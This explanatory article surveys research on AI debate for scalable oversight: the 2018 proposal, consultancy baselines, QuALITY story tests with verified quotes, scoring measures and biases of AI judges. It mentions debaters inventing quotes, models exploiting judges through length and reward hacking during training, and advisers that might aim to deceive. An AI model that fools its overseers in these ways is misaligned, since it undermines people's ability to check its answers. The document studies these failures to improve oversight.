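# Testing AI debate with judges who cannot check the facts

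## What is being tested when the judge cannot check the facts?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Researchers test the method on questions whose answers they already know, using judges who either cannot look up the answer or cannot work it out. The basic measurement is how often the judge picks the correct answer.

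### The oversight problem

Companies that build AI models rely heavily on human approval to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, engineers fit a second model to predict those ratings, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, this training rewards whatever sounds true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

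In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this line of research, Bowman (2023) gives the example of asking a model which molecules are worth exploring as drugs for a new disease. The model may be able to combine more information than any person could, but the people asking cannot tell how reliable its suggestions are, so the suggestions are close to useless.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still see whether the result is good. In the third kind of task, people cannot judge the result unaided, because it is too complicated to follow or has a flaw too subtle to notice. The paper proposes debate for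 this third kind.

Such a method is hard to test, because if nobody knows the right answer, nobody can tell whether the judge found it. Experimenters therefore choose questions with reliable known answers and hide those answers from the judge. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design of this kind in 2021, now known as sandwiching, in which a weaker group of people uses a model's help to try to match the answers of a stronger group. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the stronger group with the answer labels of existing datasets and the weaker group with language models. After the judge gives a verdict, the experimenter checks it against the label.

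### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two agents see a question and each chooses an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. One agent's win is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test separately in each setting.

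"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not hear every argument about either place, only one line of objections that ends at a point the judge can settle.

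Suppose, for example, that the judge can do only simple checks and the question is how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number. One agent states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the two halves must be wrong too, and the opponent names that half. The first agent splits that half again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which takes about twenty splits for a range of a million numbers. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

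Irving and colleagues describe debate in terms of complexity theory. *H*(*q*) stands for a quick yes-or-no check that the judge can run on a question *q*. A single adviser who supplies a proof *x* can establish claims of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some proof passes the check. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that some argument *x* survives every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With perfect players and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They call this only an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly.

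Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. Irving and colleagues had already trained the judge to name a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and they did not train it further during the debates. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each. Neither could fake a pixel, but the debater making the false claim could pick misleading ones. A search program chose the moves for both sides, trying out 10,000 continuations before each move.

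| Pixels revealed | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest side wins, liar not committed to one digit | Honest side wins, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 74.4% in debates where the liar did not have to commit to a digit. This is a closer comparison than the usual one, from 59.4% to 88.9%, because the judge chose among all ten digits in both cases. The 88.9% comes from debates where the liar had committed to a digit, so the judge only compared two, although the liar could use whichever of the nine possible lies worked best. The successful lies were also lopsided. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the empty spot where an 8 would have had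 ink.

### Debate and consultancy, step by step

Once language models could argue in prose, researchers moved to written debates. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a protocol that Kenton and colleagues then built on:

1. The experimenter takes a question and two candidate answers, one correct and one wrong.
2. Each debater receives one answer to defend. The two sets of instructions are nearly identical, and neither reveals which answer is correct.
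3. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, without seeing the other's.
4. Both read the transcript so far and write again, still simultaneously. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument.
5. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

When both debaters write at the same time, neither has the advantage of replying last, which went to the second player in the pixel game. Assigning sides departs from the 2018 proposal, though Irving and colleagues had already fixed the roles in their own experiment. They reasoned that if the honest side beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent that learns to play well will end up honest. Khan and colleagues also note that the judge in the original design needs to check only one small piece of the argument, whereas their judges weigh a whole transcript.

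Details vary between studies. In the main experiments by Michael and colleagues, the two debaters were people. They gave their opening statements simultaneously, then took turns with the judge. The judge gave a probability for each answer at every turn and decided when to stop, and the judge's score fell slightly with each extra round.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. The judge sees the same question and the same two answers but hears from only one adviser. The experimenter assigns the adviser the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The adviser and judge then take turns, with the adviser arguing for the assigned answer and the judge asking probing questions, and after several rounds the judge chooses an answer. To keep the amount of text equal, Khan and colleagues allowed the adviser 300 words per argument,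 twice a debater's limit.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one unreliable expert advises one rater who cannot check the facts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In everyday use, though, a decent model is right more than half the time and nobody orders it to defend the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and they also ran open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chose itself.

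AI researchers also use "debate" for a method in which models discuss a question to reach a better answer as a group. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds until they agreed. No copy had a side to defend, and there was no outside judge. Later versions often end in a majority vote, and Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Debate or Vote* that voting alone accounted for most of the gain. With one small model, voting averaged 76.9% across their benchmarks, against 73.8% for the best form of discussion. This result is about models pooling their answers, and it has little bearing on whether an uninformed judge can pick the honest side.

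### QuALITY and the verified quote

For a written debate, experimenters need a text that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. Many of the tests use texts from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test how well models understand long documents. The texts are about 1,500 to 6,000 words long. Hired writers read each one in full and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. One of the easier questions is what a character called Russell fears most, and the answer is being lost and alone.

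Two groups of readers then checked the questions. One had no time limit, and the other had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. Pang and colleagues labelled a question hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong and most of the untimed readers got it right, which was true of 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. Votes by groups of three new readers, who had no time limit, matched the official answer on 93.5% of a sample of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

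The unhurried readers also named the most tempting wrong option for each question. Debate researchers set that option against the correct one and drop the other two. A tempting wrong answer matters especially with AI debaters, because models trained on human approval tend to concede when they have to defend something plainly false. If the wrong side concedes, the judge scores well and researchers learn nothing about debate.

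The studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues used only the science-fiction stories in the dataset. A judge with general knowledge might guess the answer to a history question, but not what happened in an obscure story from the 1950s. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges began within five points of 50–50 in 91% of debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that without knowing what judges believed beforehand, an experimenter cannot separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew.

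If the judge cannot see the story, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a plot in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem, noting that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. The reading tests address it with verified quotes, which debaters cannot fake, just as they could not fake the pixels in the pixel game.

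In Khan and colleagues' system, debaters put markers around any passage they present as a quotation. Software converts the passage and the story to lower case, strips out the punctuation and looks for an exact match. The judge sees the passage tagged as verified if there is a match and unverified if there isn't. Khan and colleagues instructed judges to trust only verified quotes, but found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. A verified passage can also mislead, because the software does not check whether it supports the claim or what the next paragraph of the story reveals.

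Quoting also needs a limit. Bowman notes that if debaters could go on indefinitely, they would end up quoting the entire story, and the judge could read it and ignore the argument. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 250 characters of quotation per turn, so the judge saw at most about 1.8% of an average story in a full round.

### An invented example

The following debate and the story behind it are invented. Orla runs the landing beacon on a frozen moon. One night, as a freighter approaches, she switches the beacon off. The question is why. Answer A is that she wants to stop the ship from landing on ice that is about to break. Answer B is that she is taking revenge on the company for not paying her. Everyone who has read the whole story agrees on A.

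In the first round, the debater for B quotes Orla's complaint: "Eleven months, and not a credit of what they owe me." The debater for A quotes another line: "The ice under the pad had been groaning since noon." The software finds both passages in the story and tags them as verified, so the judge has a genuine quote and a plausible motive on each side.

In the second round, the debater for A argues that the wages had been overdue for months while the beacon stayed on, and quotes Orla again, "I lit it, as I had every night." The debater for B argues that ice on this moon always groans, and adds a line in which Orla laughs as the light goes out. The software finds no such line and tags it as unverified. In the last round, the debater for A points to the tag and says that nothing else connects the wages to that night. The judge picks A, which matches the label, so the experimenter records the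 verdict as correct.

Suppose the same judge had met a single adviser, assigned to B. The judge would have seen the line about the wages and might have asked whether Orla had any other reason to turn a ship away. The adviser could have answered with more about the wages. Khan and colleagues describe human judges in this position. When no contrary evidence turns up, the judge cannot tell whether the story contains none or the adviser is withholding it.

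### Information gaps and skill gaps

Orla's judge cannot see the story, but could answer the question alone after half an hour with it. This information gap is only a stand-in for the problem Bowman describes, where a person could have every relevant paper and still not know which molecule to try. A judge who sees the whole question but is worse at solving it than the debaters faces a skill gap.

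Irving and colleagues deliberately replaced "thinks better" with "knows more" because they had no models that were better than people at the tasks in question. The later reading tests used the same substitution. Kenton and colleagues call the resulting limit on the judge artificial, and added mathematics, science and logic questions on which the judge sees everything the debaters see but may be the weaker model. Khan and colleagues list the same restriction among the limitations of their study.

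The two gaps need separate treatment because a judge without the story has to rely on the debaters, while a judge who sees the whole problem can ignore them and trust its own attempt, good or bad. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the record of debate experiments as mixed, with null results especially where nothing is hidden from the judge. Anyone designing such a test first has to answer a question Geoffrey Irving raised in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In the story experiments it is knowledge of a text, but Irving suggested it may be something else for a task such as wiring a house.

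## How is a judge's accuracy scored, and against what?

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. When two different models debate, accuracy depends partly on which model argues for the correct answer, since a stronger debater may win with the wrong one. Khan and colleagues therefore measure accuracy in self-play, where two copies of the same model debate, so neither side has the better debater.

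In consultancy the judge hears only one side, so Khan and colleagues measure accuracy separately for advisers arguing for the correct answer and advisers arguing for the wrong one, then average the two. If a judge picks the correct answer 95% of the time in the first case and 60% of the time in the second, the accuracy is 77.5%.

An AI judge can be tested on each question twice, once with a truthful adviser and once with a false one, but a person would remember the story from the first time. Khan and colleagues randomly assigned their human judges a truthful or false adviser on each question, so some judges got more truthful advisers than others. A judge with the rates above who got 30 truthful advisers and 10 false ones would be right 86% of the time. Giving equal weight to the judge's accuracy with truthful advisers and with false ones brings the score back to 77.5%. The researchers could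 have given every judge an even split, but a judge who had agreed with the first several advisers would then have had reason to distrust the rest.

### The no-help and full-access baselines

A judge who guesses at random between two answers is right 50% of the time. A judge may do better without any debate, because one answer may sound more like the plot of a story, or because an AI judge saw the story in training. The no-help baseline measures this by showing the judge only the question and the two answers. The full-access baseline gives the judge the whole text, and is a rough upper limit on what a debate could achieve.

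Performance gap recovered places a protocol between the two:

performance gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − no-help accuracy) ÷ (full-access accuracy − no-help accuracy)

In the main experiment with AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters and the judge. As judge, it scored 48% without help, 75.6% after a debate and 92.5% with the text. Debate closed about 62% ((75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48)) of the gap between the scores without help and with the text. Consultancy raised the score to 54%, closing about 13% of the gap.

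The share of the gap that debate recovers depends heavily on the upper baseline. Human judges scored 60% without help and 88% after a debate, but Khan and colleagues did not run a full-access test with people. They cite 89%, the accuracy that Pang and colleagues reported for readers of the hard questions. Against that baseline, debate recovers 28 of 29 points, or 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly, and they expected the true figure to be higher than 89%. If it were 100%, debate would have recovered 70% of the gap. The lower baseline is also slightly imprecise, because the 60% comes from 24 questions and the 88% from 47 others.

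Researchers sometimes apply the same formula to something other than the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate recovered 45% of a performance gap, where performance meant how well a model solved maths problems after training. The model's best accuracy after training with an AI judge was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. It was 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge, so debate recovered about two points out of nearly five. This 45% is not comparable with the 62% above.

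### Accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right

Suppose a judge believes true advice 90% of the time and false advice 80% of the time. The judge gets the answer right by believing true advice or disbelieving false advice. If half the advice is false, accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. If only a tenth is false, it is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%. Accuracy rises because less of the advice is false, even though the judge is no better at spotting false advice.

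| Share of advice that is false | Accuracy of this judge | Accuracy of a judge who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 55% | 50% |
| One third | 67% | 67% |
| One tenth | 83% | 90% |

Once the adviser is right more than two thirds of the time, this judge would score better by agreeing with everything. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use a similar example to argue against judge accuracy as a measure. In their OpenTrust protocol, the adviser chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score higher on judge accuracy than any protocol with a strong adviser and a weak judge, even though its judge provides no oversight.

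Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time removes this problem, since a judge who trusts blindly then scores 50%. It also makes consultancy easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that if debate beats assigned consultancy, this shows only that a judge does better hearing both sides every time than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They consider that worth knowing, but not very useful for finding the best protocol.

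### Open consultancy

Fabien Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should check that debate beats this simpler method, in which the adviser chooses its own side. In his version, the judge reads the adviser's justification and estimates the probability that the chosen answer is correct, which becomes the adviser's training reward. After training, the user takes whatever answer the adviser picks.

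Roger argues that if a true answer is easier to defend convincingly than a false one, an adviser trained only to convince will learn to pick true answers, whatever other goals it may have, including deceiving people.

He also describes a case where this works better than debate. Suppose the judge is so erratic that how convincing an argument seems is mostly luck. On some scale, arguments for the correct answer average 0.1 and arguments for the wrong answer average −0.1, but both vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge compares one argument of each kind, the correct one seems more convincing only about 56% of the time. An adviser choosing a side beforehand cannot predict the luck, so it always does best to choose the correct answer, and a user who takes its answer is always right. The example assumes that the luck on the two sides is independent and that putting the arguments side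 by side does not change how convincing either one seems. Roger calls these assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 experiments with AI debaters, objected in particular to the second assumption. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one might accept either. If the false argument is as convincing as the true one, training the adviser to be convincing gives it no incentive to be truthful. In a debate, the judge has to choose between the two arguments, and each debater can attack the other's proof. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better than open consultancy with very capable AIs, but thought it was an open empirical question when the difference starts to matter and on which tasks.

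In a reply to Roger's post, one of the researchers behind the earlier experiments defended the even split. He wrote that nobody intended consultancy with half the answers wrong as a way to get answers in practice. The aim was to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each protocol, which is easiest when the judge starts with almost none. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% without supervising it, and differences between protocols become hard to detect. He added that a fair comparison for open consultancy would be a debate in which the model also picks its own answer. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline", useful to people trying to make debate work.

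So assigned consultancy is a reasonable test of whether a judge learns anything from a debate, but a poor test of whether debate would improve on asking a good model and taking its answer, which is what most people would do otherwise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses open consultancy as its main comparison for this reason.

In open consultancy, accuracy can be scored on either the judge's verdict or the adviser's own answer. Kenton and colleagues explained in an online discussion of their 2024 paper that they score the verdict because they want to know what feedback the adviser would get in training. Roger's method scores the adviser's answer. For the adviser in the table above who is wrong a tenth of the time, scoring the verdict gives 83% and scoring the answer gives 90%. But if a model hasn't been trained to convince the judge, scoring its answer only measures its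 ordinary accuracy at answering questions.

### Double consultancy and the agent score difference

Another way to strengthen the comparison is double consultancy, where one adviser argues for each answer and neither responds to the other. The judge hears both sides, as in a debate, which addresses the objection that consultancy presents only half the case. If debate still does better, the likely reason is that the debaters answered each other. Debate also uses more computation, since it runs two models where consultancy runs one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a preliminary test with a second independent adviser to see whether the extra computation alone closes the gap between consultancy and debate.

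Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer a different measure, which they call the agent score difference. They take the probability that the judge assigns to the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true answer, and the same probability when it argues for the false one. The score is the logarithm of the first minus the logarithm of the second. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes true advice at 0.9 and false advice at 0.8, it is about 0.12. The score does not depend on how often the AI lies, because it measures how much the AI gains by being truthful.

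When identical debaters write simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so this measure is equivalent to scoring the judge. In consultancy, the two are different. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate still scored higher than consultancy on this measure in a small trial with 100 questions and one judge model, which is some evidence that debate's advantage does not come only from the even split. The measure still relies on models lying competently when a prompt tells them to.

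### Confidence and unsure verdicts

A guess and a firm conviction count the same toward accuracy, so judges in several studies give a probability for each answer. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, answers assigned an 80% probability are correct 80% of the time.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A judge who gives 90% to the correct answer scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 on that question, and one who gives 90% to the wrong answer scores 0.81. A judge who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

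This score penalises exaggerated confidence. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 95% gives about 0.27, which is worse than answering 50%. Khan and colleagues showed their human judges a score of this kind during training, but many misread it and thought they would win by being as confident as possible on every question. The researchers removed the score from the interface and had the judges play a calibration game instead.

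A low Brier score requires more than calibration. A judge who always answers 50% on an evenly split set of questions is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are correct. In Khan and colleagues' main test, human judges had better Brier scores after debates than after consultancies, and they were somewhat underconfident after debates.

An overseer can also use a judge's confidence to set aside unsure verdicts and ask for help with them. When Khan and colleagues discarded every human verdict below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy rose from 88% to 94%. This implies that the judges were right on roughly 77% of the discarded questions, which is higher than the confidence they gave for any of those answers. Accuracy after discarding was higher for debate than for consultancy wherever the researchers set the threshold. It should always be reported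 with the share of questions kept, since almost any judge can look reliable by answering only the easy ones.

### Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient

In proposer-critic debate, the judge sees one answer and decides whether to accept it. The answer is no longer wrong half the time by design. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the stronger models working alone solved about 60% to 74% of the problems, depending on the model and task, so a judge who accepted every answer would have been right about as often. Researchers therefore also use measures that distinguish accepting a wrong answer from rejecting a right one.

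Suppose a judge sees 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and accepts 90% of them at random:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | *a* = 45 | *b* = 45 |
| Judge rejects | *c* = 5 | *d* = 5 |

The judge is right on *a* + *d* = 50 of the 100 answers. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. For acceptances it equals 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*), which here is 90 ÷ 140, or 0.64. The same calculation for rejections, with *d* in place of *a*, gives 10 ÷ 60, or 0.17. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.40.

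The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth:

(*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

The score runs from −1, for a judge who is always wrong, to 1, for one who is always right. For this judge, *ad* and *bc* are both 225, so the score is zero. The next table compares this judge with one who accepts half the answers at random, and with the judge from the earlier example who believes 90% of true answers and 80% of false ones.

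| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% at random | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Accepts 50% at random | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 80% of wrong answers | 55% | 0.49 | 0.14 |

The first two judges know nothing, but their macro-F1 scores differ by ten points because one of them says yes more often. The coin-flipper even scores slightly higher than the third judge, who has some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

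*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports macro-F1 because judges in consultancy tend to agree with the adviser, which would give them high accuracy whenever the adviser is usually right. But macro-F1 may rise if a critic only makes the judge reject more answers at random, even though the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A gain in macro-F1 is more convincing if it also appears on a measure where any judge who guesses at random scores zero.

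Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation for their 2026 training experiments because it uses all four cells and detects when a judge has become either too lenient or too harsh. They treat a fall in the correlation during training as the sign that the model has learned to exploit the judge. The share of answers that are wrong also affects the correlation, though less than it affects accuracy. If only a tenth of the answers are wrong, the third judge's accuracy rises from 55% to 83%, while the correlation falls from 0.14 to about 0.10.

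### Biases of AI judges

All of these measures depend on the judge responding to the arguments. Khan and colleagues found four ways their AI judges responded to something else or misjudged their own reliability.

AI judges preferred longer arguments. When debaters revised their drafts in response to criticism, the revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the other revisions or the added length had helped. They tested the effect of length in a tournament on 291 questions, in which two models wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with length. From then on, they asked debaters for 100 words, rejected drafts shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, and generated three candidates for every argument they needed so that enough would fit these limits.

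Length matters even more once a model trains against the judge. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on nearly every problem. Limits of up to 150 words curbed this but also stopped critics from fully explaining complicated errors.

The order of the answers also affected AI judges' decisions. A judge might pick A, then pick A again after the experimenter swapped the two answers and their arguments. This bias was largest in GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as the human judges when there was a debate to read. A judge who always picks A would score 100% if the correct answer always came first. Khan and colleagues had AI judges decide every debate in both orders, which gives such a judge a score of 50%.

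They also found that AI judges were overconfident, whereas people had been underconfident. In 25% of cases, GPT-4-Turbo reversed its decision after the swap and was still over 98% confident. Discarding unsure verdicts therefore helped less with AI judges, especially in consultancy, where accuracy stayed low even among the model's most confident verdicts.

The fourth bias was trust in unverified quotes. The researchers took finished debates on 150 questions and changed the tags, marking one side's genuine quotes as unverified. With the original judge instructions, this barely changed accuracy, so the judge was ignoring the tags. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to explain the tags and remind the judge to check them. After that, accuracy was high when the wrong side had lost its verified tags and low when the correct side had lost them. The researchers wanted the low figure because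 it means a debater can no longer gain by inventing quotes.

Repeated voting addresses a different problem, the randomness of a single verdict. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy in debate by about four points, and more votes did not raise it further. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Voting can only cancel mistakes that vary between attempts, and a judge who has heard only a persuasive case for the wrong answer will probably make the same mistake each time.

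Pooling several human judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately written debate on the same question, so pooling reduced the effect of weak arguments as well as careless reading, and Khan and colleagues could not tell which mattered more. Either way, a pooled score is not comparable to a single judge's score.

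None of these controls corrects a score that is high only because the wrong side conceded. Small changes to the instructions can cause such concessions. After Khan and colleagues reworded part of the adviser's prompt, concessions affected an extra 3% of the questions. They advise researchers to optimize debaters for win rate rather than judge accuracy, since a debater who concedes loses.

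## What happened when people debated before human judges?

In the first tests of written debate, people wrote the arguments and other people judged them. Researchers at New York University, including Bowman, ran three such experiments on QuALITY stories. In the first two, the arguments did not help judges. In the third, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

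### One argument for each answer

In the earliest experiment, the debaters did not reply to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read each story and defend one of two answers. Each argument could run to 500 characters and came with one to three quotes from the story. Nobody told the writers which answer was correct. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

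The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had passed a reading test. They had only 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw quotes from both sides, and in a third they saw the story, the quotes and the arguments. Clicking on a quote took them to its place in the story.

Parrish and colleagues broke down the accuracies by how they had picked the wrong answer. Some of these answers had fooled hurried readers when QuALITY was built, some had seemed the most tempting to readers of the whole story, and about half met both criteria.

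| What the judge saw | Wrong answer had done both | Had fooled hurried readers only | Had tempted full readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotes | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Judges were most accurate when they saw the quotes without the arguments. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by two to five points, which the researchers treat as no clear effect. Judges who saw everything were still one to five points more accurate than judges who saw only the story, but the quotes are enough to explain that difference. The null result therefore concerns the written arguments. Even without the arguments, judges who saw the quotes saw part of each side's case, because the writers had chosen the quotes to support their answers.

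One possible explanation is that the two writers worked independently, so neither could point out what the other had left out. Another is that judges distrusted the arguments. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges who said they used the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them, but judges who said they read the quotes did better than those who didn't. Lack of time is a less likely cause, because pilot judges with arguments did about as well in 60 seconds as in 120.

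### Adding a rebuttal

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the missing replies were the problem by hiring new freelance writers to rebut the existing arguments. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

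This time the researchers hired 32 freelance judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could consult the story throughout. They answered once after reading the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. For comparison, they answered other questions with the quotes but no arguments.

Judges could also abstain. At first, the payments made abstaining the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure. The judges were more confident than the researchers expected, so the researchers raised this threshold to 75%.

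Under the first payment scheme, judges got 72.8% of questions right after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. With only the quotes, they got 74.8% right both times. Under the stricter scheme, judges abstained more often, and by the second judgement they were right on about 83% of the questions they answered, with or without arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy under either scheme.

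Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain the result. Parrish and colleagues read four stories and scored the arguments about them out of ten, according to whether a better argument was possible. The averages were all above seven, and 85% to 90% of the rebuttals clearly answered the opposing argument. The researchers suspected that the questions were the cause. When one answer was plainly false, its defender had to mislead or lie and was at a strong disadvantage. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were partly defensible.

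People wrote the arguments in both experiments, so weak AI debaters cannot explain the null results. Quanta Magazine, however, describes a 2022 study, apparently one of these two, in which language models wrote the arguments.

### Competitive debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues kept the dataset but changed nearly everything else. They hid the story completely from the judge, let the judge question the debaters, and recruited people experienced in arguing. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive debating. One of the researchers described this as hiring half the team in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Six others were members of the research team, three of them experienced debaters, and the last was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal reasoning. All 19 both debated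 and judged, on different stories, and leaderboards ranked them in each role.

The researchers illustrate the difference between the protocols with a question about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sells weapons to two Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wants them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater for the wrong answer had a good quote, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After one round, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance of being right. The opponent later quoted a scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer.

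In a consultancy on the same question, another judge heard only from an adviser assigned to the wrong answer. This judge suspected a trick and asked what a dishonest debater would quote for the other side. The adviser mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice. After eleven turns from the adviser, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

Over the whole experiment, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In consultancies, advisers assigned to the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% rather than 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge in a debate can give some credit to a claim the opponent fails to refute, whereas an adviser has to back up everything with quotes.

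The researchers estimated the best score a judge could hope for by asking debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters said it was wrong in about 3% of cases and a toss-up in 10%, which puts that score at around 92.5%. The top half of the judges came close to it or exceeded it, each getting at least 90% of their debates right, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates between them.

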